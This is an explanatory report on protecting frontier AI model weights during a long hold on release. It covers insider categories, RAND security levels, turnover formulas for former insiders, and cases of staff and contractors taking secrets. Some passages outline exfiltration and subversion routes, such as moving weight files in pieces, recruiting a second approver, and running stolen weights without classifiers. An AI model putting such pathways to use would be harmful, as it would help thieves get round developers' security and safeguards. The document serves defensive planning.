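# Current and Former Insiders During a Long Hold on a Frontier AI Model

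## What a model hold is and who counts as an insider

A model hold is a period in which the developer of a frontier AI model (one of the most capable models of its day) keeps the trained model unreleased and its weights secret. The weights are the file of numbers that makes up a trained model, and anyone who copies the file can run the model, so a hold lasts only as long as the developer keeps the file out of other hands. Both outside hackers and insiders threaten a hold. An insider is anyone the developer has given access to its systems, premises or secrets, whether or not it employs them. Insiders come and go during a hold while the secret stays the same, and a foreign intelligence service that fails with one of them can try another, or try the same person again later. No developer has yet held a frontier model for years, so anyone reasoning about a long hold has to use some arithmetic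 to combine evidence from short cases at AI companies with the record of other secrets.

### Weights, and why one copy is enough

Training a model means repeatedly adjusting a very large set of numbers to improve the model's outputs. The final numbers, called the weights, contain most of what the developer paid for. Someone who stole the weights would still need a cluster of AI chips and engineers who can operate it, which is a serious obstacle for an individual but a small one for a large state.

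A thief needs only one copy of the model, because it loses no quality and can be duplicated at will. The original stays in place, so the developer may not notice the theft. Changing passwords afterwards does not affect the stolen file. The Israeli news site ynet, in *חשש בארה"ב* (2026), adds that a thief could run the model without some of the developer's safety mechanisms and without any supervision.

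Many safeguards are separate programs that run alongside the model. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, described its products and their dangers in its *Risk Report* (2026). According to a security blogger's commentary on it, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), two of the company's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, have identical weights. The difference is that Fable 5 has a broader set of classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous requests and answers. Someone who stole the weights could leave these filters behind. The stolen model would keep any reluctance it learned in training, though further training can remove much of that too.

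Using a model is different from holding its weights. A user sends text to the developer's servers, often through an API (an interface for other programs), and gets text back, while the weights stay on the servers. In April 2026, contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained an API key. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the key gave access for about two weeks to models including Mythos Preview, a forerunner of Mythos 5. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody had reached the weights. If the contractors had taken the weights, Anthropic could not have ended their access by canceling a key.

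Using a model can still leak part of what its weights contain. In distillation, someone trains another model on the first model's outputs, producing an imitation that is often useful. Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if it gathers roughly 10,000 transcripts or more and brings a real improvement on tests of high-risk abilities such as cyber-offence. Anthropic has also noticed that blocking distillation and checking customers more strictly makes stealing the weights relatively more attractive, because the other routes become harder. A hold that ends all outside use closes all of those other routes, so theft would be the only way left to get at the model, although a developer that serves no customers also needs fewer machines with the weights on them.

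### Recent holds and things that resemble them

In an essay of 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced several kinds of restraint, including a delay of at least six weeks to pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for the company's next model. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the main purpose was to allow time to secure model weights and improve alignment, the work of making a model's behaviour match what its developers intend. Amodei said that no security incident lay behind the delay. The delay is preparation for guarding a model rather than a hold, because there are no new weights to steal until pretraining starts.

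Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. This creates a hold whenever the company has a finished model waiting, and the hold's length depends on how quickly the filters improve. Another measure in the essay is an experimental 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new frontier model for research on more capable successors. The wait restricts what employees do with the model, but the weights still need guarding during that time.

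The closest match to the definition is a model that a laboratory uses only internally. By August 2026 Anthropic had developed two successors to Mythos 5, called Model 1 and Model 2. Model 2 was the more capable, and SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) describes heavy use of it inside the company for writing software and automating engineering work. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic had no plans to release it. A model that employees use every day has to stay loaded on running machines, and people have to operate those machines. A developer could in principle move a shelved model to offline storage and give almost nobody access, so far fewer people would be exposed to it.

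Security rules for AI companies were mostly developed for models that the public can use. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on internal models, describes OpenAI's safety framework as an apparent exception because OpenAI acknowledges in it that an internal model may need stronger protection than a released one. The essay proposes that security for internal models should, at a minimum, be able to defeat the ordinary operations of a leading state's hackers.

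Some restrictions have come from government. In June 2026, days after unveiling Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic took them offline to comply with a US directive that blocked foreign nationals from using them. O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that two weeks later the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. At the government's request, OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to approved customers and expected a broader release within weeks. These were partial holds, since selected outsiders could use the models while the weights stayed with the developers.

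### Why some people plan for years

These cases are all recent, and the completed ones lasted weeks or months. Interest in holds that last years comes from a dispute about how fast AI development as a whole should go. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the view of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that making the risk very small requires "many years of slowdown". The group's members do not think researchers are a year or two away from knowing, with high confidence, how to align an AI much more capable than people. They also think the American lead over China is far shorter than the time required, so an international agreement will probably be needed. They would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, try very hard to negotiate, and resume slowly only if the talks failed and China seemed set on racing. In their modelling,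 Anthropic's six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which they think is slightly too low.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that the benefits are great. He also believes that safe development is possible, and adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. But he wants a slower pace, and he counts a developer's willingness to hold a model back "when something looks wrong" among the things safety depends on, so a reader who agrees with him about the pause can still expect holds.

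Neither side spells out a hold lasting years, but one can be inferred from the longer of the two timetables. If a developer finishes a model it considers too dangerous to release, and the safety research takes years, somebody has to guard the weights in the meantime.

Frontier models age quickly. Amodei wrote that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If one company shelved a model and its rivals carried on, the model would probably be unremarkable within a year or two, and a foreign intelligence service would have little reason to keep pursuing it. Secrets about a shelved model stay valuable for years mainly when rivals slow down too, as they would under the international agreement that the AI Futures Project wants.

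### Four kinds of insider

What an insider could give a thief depends on the insider's job. For a hold, it is useful to divide insiders into people who can read the weights, people who can obtain or grant access to them, people who run the machines or buildings, and people who only know how the protection works. One person may belong to several groups.

An engineer who can read the weights could copy them, or lend a thief the account and device needed to do so. Getting the copy out is harder, because a frontier model's file is far larger than a typical stolen document and Anthropic limits how much data can leave its network at a time. An insider might try to move the file in pieces, but that takes time and gives the company more chances to notice.

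In this report, access holders are both the people who can read the weights and the people who can obtain or grant permission to read them. Managers who approve requests, administrators of the login system and engineers who can change the code that enforces permissions may never open the weights file, but they could approve an accomplice's request or quietly loosen a rule. Anthropic requires two people to approve access to weights. This stops one person from getting access alone, but it also makes a dishonest approver worth recruiting, because a thief who already has one cooperative employee needs only one more.

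Data-centre technicians, cloud engineers, guards and cleaners are a more mixed group, and many work for other companies. A guard could let a stranger into a server room, and a technician could attach a device to a machine or keep a disk meant to be destroyed. How much someone could obtain in these ways depends on whether the developer encrypts the weights on disk and in memory, and on who controls the keys. Outside personnel now also include embedded evaluators, who work inside an AI company as assessors with access like an employee's, though what they can reach varies with the arrangement.

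Finally, there are people with path knowledge, who know where the weights are, how the developer guards them and who can reach them, but cannot reach the weights themselves. Such a person could tell an intelligence service which employee to approach, or which alarm nobody checks. Anthropic treats this knowledge as sensitive. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that the company's report listed ten controls on its weights and blacked out the caveats on six of them, without identifying the six. Anyone who has read the full text knows which controls have the weaknesses. A company can cancel a departing employee's account in a minute, but what the employee remembers stays useful until the company changes those systems.

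### How Anthropic divides insiders

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets safeguards for increasingly capable models, classifies insider risks by access to systems that process model weights. In version 2.2, effective 14 May 2025, a "basic" insider risk comes from someone who has neither persistent nor time-limited access to those systems. A "sophisticated" insider risk comes from someone who has persistent access or can request time-limited access. The word "sophisticated" is misleading because the classification doesn't depend on skill.

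The distinction between basic and sophisticated insiders determined which threats Anthropic promised to defend against. ASL-3, short for AI Safety Level 3, is a set of protections that the company introduced alongside the model Claude Opus 4 (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). One of its two aims is to make the weights harder to steal. In version 2.2 of its policy, the company promised robust controls against basic insiders but placed sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders outside the scope of ASL-3. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) calls this change a minor revision of a footnote. The policy had previously explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new wording excluded every access holder, whether or not a foreign government was behind them.

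Readers of the policy have disagreed about whom "insider" covers. The broad reading includes anyone with physical or digital access to machines that process the weights, some of which are in other companies' data centres. The narrow reading includes only Anthropic's own workforce, because the policy deals with vendors separately, under supply chain. The broad reading better fits the question a hold raises, because a copy of the weights is equally complete whoever employed the person who made it.

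Anthropic replaced version 2.2 with a complete rewrite, version 3.0, in February 2026 and had reached version 3.3 by 26 May. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic kept the ASL-3 measures in force in the rewrite and recommended that the industry protect itself against insiders up to and including the chief executive. But in its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic still put sophisticated insiders out of scope for its weight security, along with state attackers who chain together previously unknown software flaws. It wrote that no frontier developer, itself included, met the bar of protecting against them.

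### RAND's security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by RAND, an American nonprofit research organisation, sets out the five security levels usually used to compare companies. Each level corresponds to the most capable kind of attacker that a developer could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers the developer can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts |
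| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats |
| SL4 | Standard operations by the most capable state hacking organisations |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by those same organisations |

The insiders mentioned at SL3 are people such as a disgruntled employee acting for private reasons. If a foreign service recruits an employee and supplies them with tools and instructions, that employee is part of a state operation and belongs with the two highest levels. The mention of insiders at SL3 can therefore give a false sense of comfort.

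On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were at or just below SL3, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). Brianna Rosen, who once served on the National Security Council and has examined both companies' security, told the paper on the record that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) lists the remedies she named: isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and reducing employee access to sensitive information. All of these could slow the companies' work on their models.

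Anthropic disputed the newspaper's description of the assessments and said that RAND had carried them out without access to its internal systems. Reuters could not verify the story independently. The lack of access casts some doubt on the exact rating, because an outsider can hardly tell a company just under SL3 from one just over it. That doubt matters much less for a hold, because the attackers who would work on one for years are state services. Stopping them takes SL4 or SL5, and Anthropic had already conceded in August that it could not stop the most capable of them.

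Anthropic does not expect preventing theft of the model to get easier with time. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* summarizes several reasons the company gave in the risk report itself: new computing capacity keeps coming online at providers whose security varies, attackers gain from better AI faster than defenders do, and the incentive to steal keeps rising. These reasons don't cover the developer's own staff, which would also change over a hold of several years.

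## How staff turnover adds former insiders

If a developer gives 200 people access to a model's weights, the same 200 are unlikely to all have access three years later. Some will resign, others will move to different work inside the company, and their successors will need the same permissions. The number of people with access can therefore stay constant while the number who have ever had it keeps rising. Two short formulas show how fast the second number grows, and figures on staff turnover at AI companies give a rough idea of realistic inputs.

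### Everyone who has ever held access

Let A be the number of access holders at any one time, and r the replacement rate, meaning the share of them that the developer replaces in a year. The developer then gives access to rA new people a year, or rAt new people over t years. Adding the original A gives everyone who has ever held access:

A + rAt = A(1 + rt)

If 200 people hold access and 35% of them are replaced each year, 70 people give up access annually and 70 newcomers receive it. After five years, 550 people have held access at some point, including 350 newcomers. Of the 550, 200 still hold it and 350 are former insiders.

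These inputs are illustrative, because outsiders do not know how many people at any frontier developer can reach the weights or how often the company replaces them. The formula assumes that A stays constant and that no newcomer has had access before. If the number of access holders grew steadily from 200 to 400 over the five years, with the same 35% replacement rate, the total would be 925 instead of 550. If some former employees returned to their old jobs, the total would be slightly lower.

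The formula uses the average replacement rate, so it still holds when some jobs turn over faster than others. Suppose 100 senior people never leave, while the other 100 positions change hands at 70% a year. The average replacement rate is still 35%, and the total after five years is still 550. A company could therefore truthfully describe its core team as stable and still produce former insiders at this pace.

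### When old knowledge goes stale

Someone who lost access four years ago may know little that would still help a thief. To allow for this, let d be the yearly rate at which former insiders' knowledge goes stale, and let F be the number of former insiders who still know something useful. Departures add rA people a year to F, and staleness removes dF people a year. Starting from zero, F after t years is (rA/d)(1 − e^(−dt)), and adding the current access holders gives the useful pool:

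A + (rA/d)(1 − e^(−dt))

With d = 0.5, about 17 months after a group of people leaves, half of them no longer know anything useful. With the same 200 access holders and 35% replacement rate, there are about 329 people with useful knowledge after five years.

| Years into the hold | People who have ever held access | Useful pool (d = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 200 |
| 1 | 270 | 255 |
| 2 | 340 | 288 |
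| 3 | 410 | 309 |
| 5 | 550 | 329 |
| 10 | 900 | 339 |

The useful pool levels off at 340, where 70 former insiders drop out each year and 70 new ones replace them. Most of the growth comes in the first three years. In general, the ceiling is A(1 + r/d), so it depends on how fast people leave (r) compared with how fast their knowledge ages (d). If d were 0.2, the useful pool would reach about 421 after five years and keep rising towards 550. If d were 1, it would never exceed 270.

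Both totals count people equally, though a former insider with a fading memory of the alarm system is much less dangerous than an engineer who can open the file today. The totals also exclude contractors and others who know how the protection works but never had access.

### How fast people leave AI companies

The most widely quoted figures on staff retention come from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm whose software tracks the careers of more than 650 million people. According to Dataconomy, SignalFire took employees hired at least two years earlier and counted how many were still at the company at the end of their second year. If people leave at a steady yearly rate r, the share remaining after two years is e^(−2r). Solving for r gives the departure rate to use in the first formula.

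| Company | Still there after two years | Implied departures per year | Ever held access after five years, from 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | about 11% | 310 |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | about 12% | 320 |
| OpenAI | 67% | about 20% | 400 |
| Meta | 64% | about 22% | 420 |

All four rates are well below the 35% in the worked example. Resignations alone would not produce a replacement rate that high. The rest would most likely come from reassignment within the company, which also ends a person's need for access.

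SignalFire's figure for Anthropic is based on a small group of employees. Pasricha, in *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*, reported that Anthropic grew from 85 employees to 300 in one year, probably 2023. Anyone who had completed two years there by May 2025, when SignalFire published its figure, had joined when the company had a few hundred people at most. Early employees of a start-up often have unusually strong reasons to stay, such as large shareholdings and friendships with the founders, so later hires may leave sooner.

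Newer figures come from Zeki Data, a British company that used public information from August 2026 to follow 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that DeepMind was hiring about 12 people for each one who left in the spring of 2023, but only about two by the summer of 2026. In 2025, Meta hired 3 people for each departure, OpenAI 5.7 and Anthropic 22.

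Calculating a turnover rate from these ratios also requires the laboratory's growth rate. A laboratory that hires 40% of its headcount in a year and loses 20% has a ratio of 2 to 1, and so does one that hires 10% and loses 5%. Zeki put annual growth in research and engineering staff at about 152% for Anthropic and 97% for OpenAI. If Anthropic hires 22 people for each one who leaves, its net gain is 21 people per departure, so growth of 152% implies that about 7% of the staff present at the start of the year leave during it. The same calculation gives about 21% for OpenAI. As shares of average headcount over the year, which is much larger than starting headcount at these growth rates, the figures are nearer 4% and 14%. These results are rough because the growth rates may be averages over several years, while the ratios are for 2025 alone, but they are consistent with SignalFire's finding that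 OpenAI loses people considerably faster than Anthropic.

A company with a very high hiring ratio can look stable even when most of its employees are new. Mentat's *The first frontier lab files* (2026) gives Anthropic roughly 5,000 employees in June 2026. The figure is loose and comes from a secondary source, but if it is close to right, more than nine in ten employees joined after the company had 300. Such growth adds insiders much faster than departures do, unless the company denies most new hires access to the weights. The growth also can't continue through a long hold. Once hiring slows to the pace of departures, the hiring ratio falls to 1 to 1, even if nobody has become more likely to leave.

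### Turnover among the people who matter

Turnover among access holders may be higher or lower than company-wide turnover. It could be lower because a careful developer would give access to people it has known for years, who tend to be settled and well paid. But rivals most want to hire the researchers who work most closely with a frontier model, which could make it higher. Zeki's data offer slight evidence of this. Of the people who left DeepMind in the past year, 19.2% specialized in language models or systems that combine text with images or sound, compared with 15.6% of those who joined. The gap is modest, and the data don't show who could read the weights. Zeki also left managers and executives out of its count, although some of them can approve access.

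The 2021 paper on AlphaFold2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, provides a complete list of one small team's members. Nolan reports that 13 of the 29 named authors have since left the company. That is about 12% a year, almost exactly the rate that SignalFire's figure implies for DeepMind as a whole. But DeepMind also moved most of the original authors to other projects in a single year, according to the Financial Times, so reassignment in that year affected more people than five years of resignations. AlphaFold2 is not a held model and its author list is not a list of access holders, but the case shows that a replacement rate of 35% or more is possible when a company changes its priorities.

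The departures of 2026 also show people leaving in groups. After a first group left Thinking Machines Lab, the start-up led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, for OpenAI, Fortune (2026) reported in January that at least two more researchers were leaving, one of them also for OpenAI. *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (Axios, 2026) reports that by the beginning of August Lilian Weng had become the fourth co-founder to leave within a year, reportedly to return to OpenAI. In June, Google DeepMind lost Noam Shazeer, a leader of its Gemini models, to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic within 48 hours. Kahn (2026) recalls in *As top talent leaves Google DeepMind* that the laboratory once boasted that nobody ever left. Two of Jumper's AlphaFold colleagues soon followed him. In August, four more senior Google researchers, including the chief scientist Jeff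 Dean, left to found a company together.

The formulas spread departures evenly over the year, so they miss this clustering. When several members of one team join the same rival, they can piece together a fuller account of their old employer's systems than any of them could give alone. Their new employer is also easy to identify. About 60% of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic (a quarter), Meta (21%) or OpenAI (14%).

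Some of these people had left before. Shazeer quit Google, co-founded the chatbot company Character.ai and came back in 2024, before leaving again for OpenAI. Each return makes the first formula overcount slightly, because it counts the same person twice. Returning employees have also spent time elsewhere, with colleagues and contacts the company knows less about.

### What a leaver still knows

If a company finds and closes all of a person's accounts on their last day, their credentials become worthless immediately. How long their knowledge stays useful depends on what it is about.

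Design knowledge, meaning how the model works and how the developer trained it, ages quickly in a fast-moving field. DeepMind has put a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive research papers, which suggests that the company expects them to lose much of their commercial value in that time. But a held model doesn't change, so a former engineer's account of its file size, file format and the software needed to run it stays correct for as long as the developer keeps the model in that form. The account would help a thief recognise the right file and get a stolen copy running, though it would not give them the weights.

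Procedures cover who approves a request for access, how guards check visitors and how quickly someone responds to an alarm. A former insider's knowledge of a procedure stays accurate until the developer changes it. A company that doubles in size every year constantly has to rebuild its internal systems, so what former staff know goes out of date without anyone intending it. Nothing forces such changes in a quiet hold with a small team and a shelved model, so knowledge of procedures might last longer than experience at today's AI companies would suggest.

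The names a leaver knows go out of date at the turnover rate used in the first formula. If the developer replaces access holders at rate r, the share of a leaver's former colleagues who still have access after t years is e^(−rt). At 35% a year, about half of them still have access after two years and about a sixth after five. At 11% a year, more than half still have access after five. So a company with low turnover produces fewer former insiders, but each of them can identify current access holders for longer. Even an outdated name may be useful, since it belongs to another former insider.

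Knowledge of weaknesses varies most in how long it stays useful. A software fix can make it worthless overnight, but a weakness that comes from a building's layout or dependence on a supplier may remain for years because removing it is slow and expensive. Former employees usually can't tell whether the company has fixed a particular flaw, so a thief would have to check before relying on it.

This spread can make the useful pool larger than a single average value of d would suggest. Suppose half of the 70 people who lose access each year know only things that go stale quickly, at d = 1, and the other half know things that last, at d = 0.1. The average rate is 0.55, slightly faster than in the original example. Yet the useful pool after five years is about 372 instead of 329, and it keeps rising towards 585, because people with long-lasting knowledge accumulate while the others drop out of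 the pool. The slowest-ageing secrets therefore largely determine the size of the pool in a hold of many years.

People who leave a company pass on some of what they know as a normal part of finding a new job. More than 400 former Apple employees work at OpenAI, and Apple is suing the company. Axios reports that Apple alleges OpenAI used internal Apple code names to draw confidential information from job candidates. No court has yet decided whether this is true, but the method is plausible because someone who knows a project's code name can ask precise questions and seem to know the answers already.

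California, where several of the leading AI companies are based, gives employers little legal help in keeping this knowledge from rivals. Courts in some other states accept the doctrine of inevitable disclosure, which lets an employer argue that a former employee will unavoidably use its secrets in a similar new job. California rejects this doctrine. According to Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, neither possessing a trade secret nor being likely to use it later counts as misappropriation there. Former employees still owe confidentiality to the company they left, but they can immediately start the same kind of work for a competitor.

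### Files taken around a departure

Someone who copies files before leaving takes details that nobody could memorize. Two cases from AI companies show this, and they differ in how long before leaving the person started copying.

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal Google Cloud account, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages described Google's custom chips and the software that links thousands of chips into one machine for training and running large models. During the same period, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and began founding another. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the material to his own computer.

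A jury convicted former Google engineer Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions but let the theft convictions stand (The Next Web, *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*). Economic espionage requires proof that the thief meant or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. The judge saw no sign at trial that Ding's colleagues in China belonged to the government or that he intended to give it the secrets, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). Ding received a sentence of one year minus a day in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). He is appealing,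 and the State Department has since sanctioned his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). Legally, then, the case is a theft for a business, not a proven recruitment by Chinese intelligence.

The case of Xuechen Li moved much faster. Li was one of about 20 engineers on the initial team at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and had access to components across all of its technology. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) alleges that he copied confidential files from his work laptop to his own storage on 25 July 2025, the same day he received the last of about $7 million from selling company shares. He resigned three days later, after accepting a job at OpenAI. On 1 August, his last day, he signed the certificate xAI requires from departing employees, confirming that he had searched for company documents and returned them. xAI says that he deleted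 logs and renamed files to hide the copying, and that he later admitted it in writing with his lawyer present.

These are one side's claims. In September 2025 the court issued a temporary restraining order, and OpenAI withdrew its offer to Li. xAI had sought the order to keep Li out of related work while it recovered its material. Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reported that Li's lawyer was worried about what the order might make Li reveal in a possible criminal case. xAI also sued OpenAI and lost. The judge found that xAI had not adequately alleged that OpenAI acquired or used the secrets or encouraged anyone to take them. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* reported that she also rejected an amended complaint, in which xAI tried to present ordinary interview questions about past projects as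 encouragement to steal. That ruling concerned OpenAI's conduct and did not decide whether Li took the files.

Neither case is known to have involved model weights. Unlike documents and source code, a frontier model's file is too large to upload from a laptop. But the documents Ding took described the kind of infrastructure a company uses to train and run its models, so a departing employee's files could contain much of the path knowledge a thief would otherwise have to piece together from people's memories. Such files can also be useful very soon. Beck Reed Riden describes an earlier lawsuit between two self-driving-car companies, WeRide and AllRide. AllRide had demonstrated advanced driving only ten weeks after an employee's last day at WeRide. WeRide's expert said AllRide could not have developed this independently in that time, and the court found the evidence sufficient for a preliminary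 injunction.

CERT, a security research group at Carnegie Mellon University that has collected many cases of insider theft, has found that people who steal intellectual property often do so within about a month of resigning. Li's alleged copying and Ding's final download fit this pattern, but Ding's uploads began about a year and a half before he left. If Google had examined only his last month, it could have caught the download, but the uploaded material had already been in his personal account for months. The pattern may also look stronger than it is, because employers examine departing employees' activity most closely and so are more likely to discover thefts near a resignation.

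People can try to collect secrets by recording conversations instead of copying files. Federal prosecutors have charged a former OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device behind a television in an executive conference room, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room*. If the charge is true, a product engineer could have heard discussions that his computer permissions would not have given him access to.

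### Would a hold make people leave?

All of these turnover figures come from companies that were racing to release models. A hold could raise the replacement rate. Top researchers told Axios that they care about access to computing power, influence over what a company builds and freedom to pursue their own technical approach. A researcher whose job is to make models more capable would lose some of each in a long hold. Some also fear that AI will automate much of their work, leaving only a few years in which they can earn such high pay, which would make waiting costly for them.

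DeepMind is a partial comparison. Its hiring ratio worsened as it tightened its publication rules, and Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, connects the two. Researchers who had joined to do open scientific work could no longer publish it freely. A hold would involve more secrecy than those rules did. But current and former DeepMind employees also told Nolan about rivals' pay offers, low morale and the attraction of shares in companies about to go public, so it is not known how much the publication rules alone contributed.

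Money may also become a weaker reason to stay. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) in October, a step towards letting the public buy its shares. Employees who expect a listing have a reason to stay until they can sell their shares, but less reason afterwards. Amodei has reportedly worried that some newcomers joined Anthropic for the money rather than the mission. Those employees would have the least reason to stay through a hold.

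Others might resign on principle, some because they think the company is withholding a useful model for no good reason, and others because they object to it having trained such a model at all or still using it internally. No long hold has happened yet, so there is no data on how many employees would resign for these reasons.

A developer can reduce the number of idle researchers by giving them other work. In a comment on StanislavKrym's (2026) *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Roger Dearnaley pointed out that Anthropic, besides delaying training, was moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. This keeps them employed and might persuade some to stay. They may still be in the pool of current and former insiders, because anyone who loses access to the weights in the move becomes a former insider, and anyone whose safety research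 requires the weights remains an access holder.

Whether people leave also depends on where they can go. If one company holds its model while its rivals carry on, a frustrated researcher can join one of them within weeks. If an international agreement slowed every major laboratory, the rivals would have idle researchers of their own. Resignations would probably fall, although any laboratory outside the agreement would become more attractive to people who wanted to keep working at the frontier. Turnover estimates based on today's figures may therefore be too high for the holds most worth attacking, those in which rivals have slowed down too.

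However, a hold also lets the developer reduce A. A model with no customers needs fewer engineers to run it, and a shelved model needs almost none. Suppose the developer cuts access from 200 people to 50 on the first day and replaces 35% of the 50 each year. The 150 people who lose access remain in the pool because they still know what they learned. With d = 0.5, the useful pool is about 155 after one year, compared with 255 without the cut, and about 94 after five years, compared with 329. If the smaller team were so unhappy that half of it had to be replaced each year, the five-year figure would rise only to about 108.

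On these assumptions, cutting access early matters far more than any plausible change in the resignation rate. The benefit takes a year or two to appear because many recent users lose access at once, and their knowledge is freshest in the first months of a hold. Only a developer that can do without the model can make this cut. Anthropic's employees use Model 2 heavily for software and engineering work, and a company that depends on its held model in this way has to keep enough people with access to run it.

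## Contractors, cloud staff and outside evaluators

A developer that cuts access to a shelved model from 200 employees to 50 still depends on people it does not employ. Cloud companies own many of the machines that process the weights, manufacturers repair those machines, and other vendors supply the software that monitors them. If the developer promises to keep the model shelved, outsiders may also want to send people to check. The developer usually knows much less about these people than about its own staff.

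### What each group can reach

AI companies publish very little about their contractors, so most of this table is inference from how such work is usually organised.

| Group | What they can reach | Who usually vets them | How often they change | Does the developer know their names? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre and cloud employees | Machines that process the weights | The cloud company | At the cloud company's turnover rate, plus moves between sites | Only a few contacts |
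| Hardware maintenance crews | Opened machines, disks and cables | The manufacturer or its subcontractor | Sometimes from one visit to the next | Rarely; the data centre keeps the visitor log |
| Security and software vendors | Logs, alarms and login systems, sometimes with administrator rights | The vendor | Whenever the vendor changes its team | Account names, which several people may share |
| Contract evaluators | Models, internal documents and staff | Their employer and the developer | By project or contract | Yes, for those who work inside |
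| Government testers | Test versions of models and details of safeguards | Their government | With postings and budgets | The testers, but not everyone who reads their reports |

Maintenance crews handle the hardware directly. An AI chip's memory loses its contents when the power goes off, so a technician who takes a failed chip gets no data from it. A disk keeps its contents, but they are unreadable if the developer encrypted them and stores the keys elsewhere. A technician could also add something, such as a device that copies data passing through a cable. A company that uses its held model every day has to admit repair crews often because some of its hardware is always failing, while a model in offline storage may go months without a visit.

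A security vendor's software needs broad permissions to see what other programs are doing, so an engineer at the vendor who can alter an update could reach machines in a data centre they have never visited. The vendor's staff also know which alarms the customer has turned on, which is very useful path knowledge.

Government testers know a lot about a company's models, but much of it would be of little use to someone trying to steal the weights. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists what the company gave to two government bodies that test AI systems: versions of its models ranging from completely unprotected to fully safeguarded, the design of its filters, known vulnerabilities and live scores from the classifiers. The list does not include the weights, and knowing how to get past a filter mainly helps someone misuse a released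 model. The testers' acquaintance with the company's staff might be more useful to a thief, since the two sides were in daily contact during critical phases.

### How subcontracting hides turnover

Suppose a developer rents machines from a cloud company, which hires a facilities firm, which gets its technicians from a staffing agency. The developer has a contract only with the cloud company. When a technician quits, the agency sends another and the facilities firm issues a new badge, but the developer's records don't change. If the agency fills 40 posts and replaces 60% of the technicians each year, the formula from the previous section gives 160 current and former technicians after five years. If the developer asked each year how many technicians worked on its machines, the answer would always be 40.

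Shared accounts have the same effect. If a vendor's whole support team logs in under one name, the log shows a single user for years, even as people join and leave the team. Reassignments within a contractor are also hard for the developer to notice. A technician who starts working on another customer's machines becomes a former insider, but nobody at the developer hears about it, so nobody checks what the technician took or reminds them of their duty of confidentiality.

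Subcontracting can also make one long-serving insider look like several short-serving ones. Harold Martin worked for at least seven private companies between 1993 and 2016, on contracts with several US government agencies, so each employer knew him for only part of that time. For about two decades he took secret material home and kept it in his house, car and shed. Prosecutors said investigators had seized about 50 terabytes of data, though it is unclear how much was classified. The FBI arrested him in 2016, while he was working for the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton, which had earlier assigned him to the National Security Agency (NSA). He pleaded guilty in 2019 to keeping national defence information and received nine years in prison.

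Martin's case also suggests that the size of a weights file gives limited protection. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up about two terabytes. If even a twentieth of the data investigators seized came from secret systems, he removed more than that from them. He had many years to do it, and a long hold would also give a thief years.

Edward Snowden worked on NSA contracts for Dell, partly as a system administrator, before moving to Booz Allen Hamilton in the spring of 2013. He later told the South China Morning Post that he took the new job because it gave him access to lists of machines the NSA had hacked. Within about three months he had flown to Hong Kong and given journalists a large collection of secret documents. In staffing records, his move would have looked like ordinary turnover between two approved suppliers.

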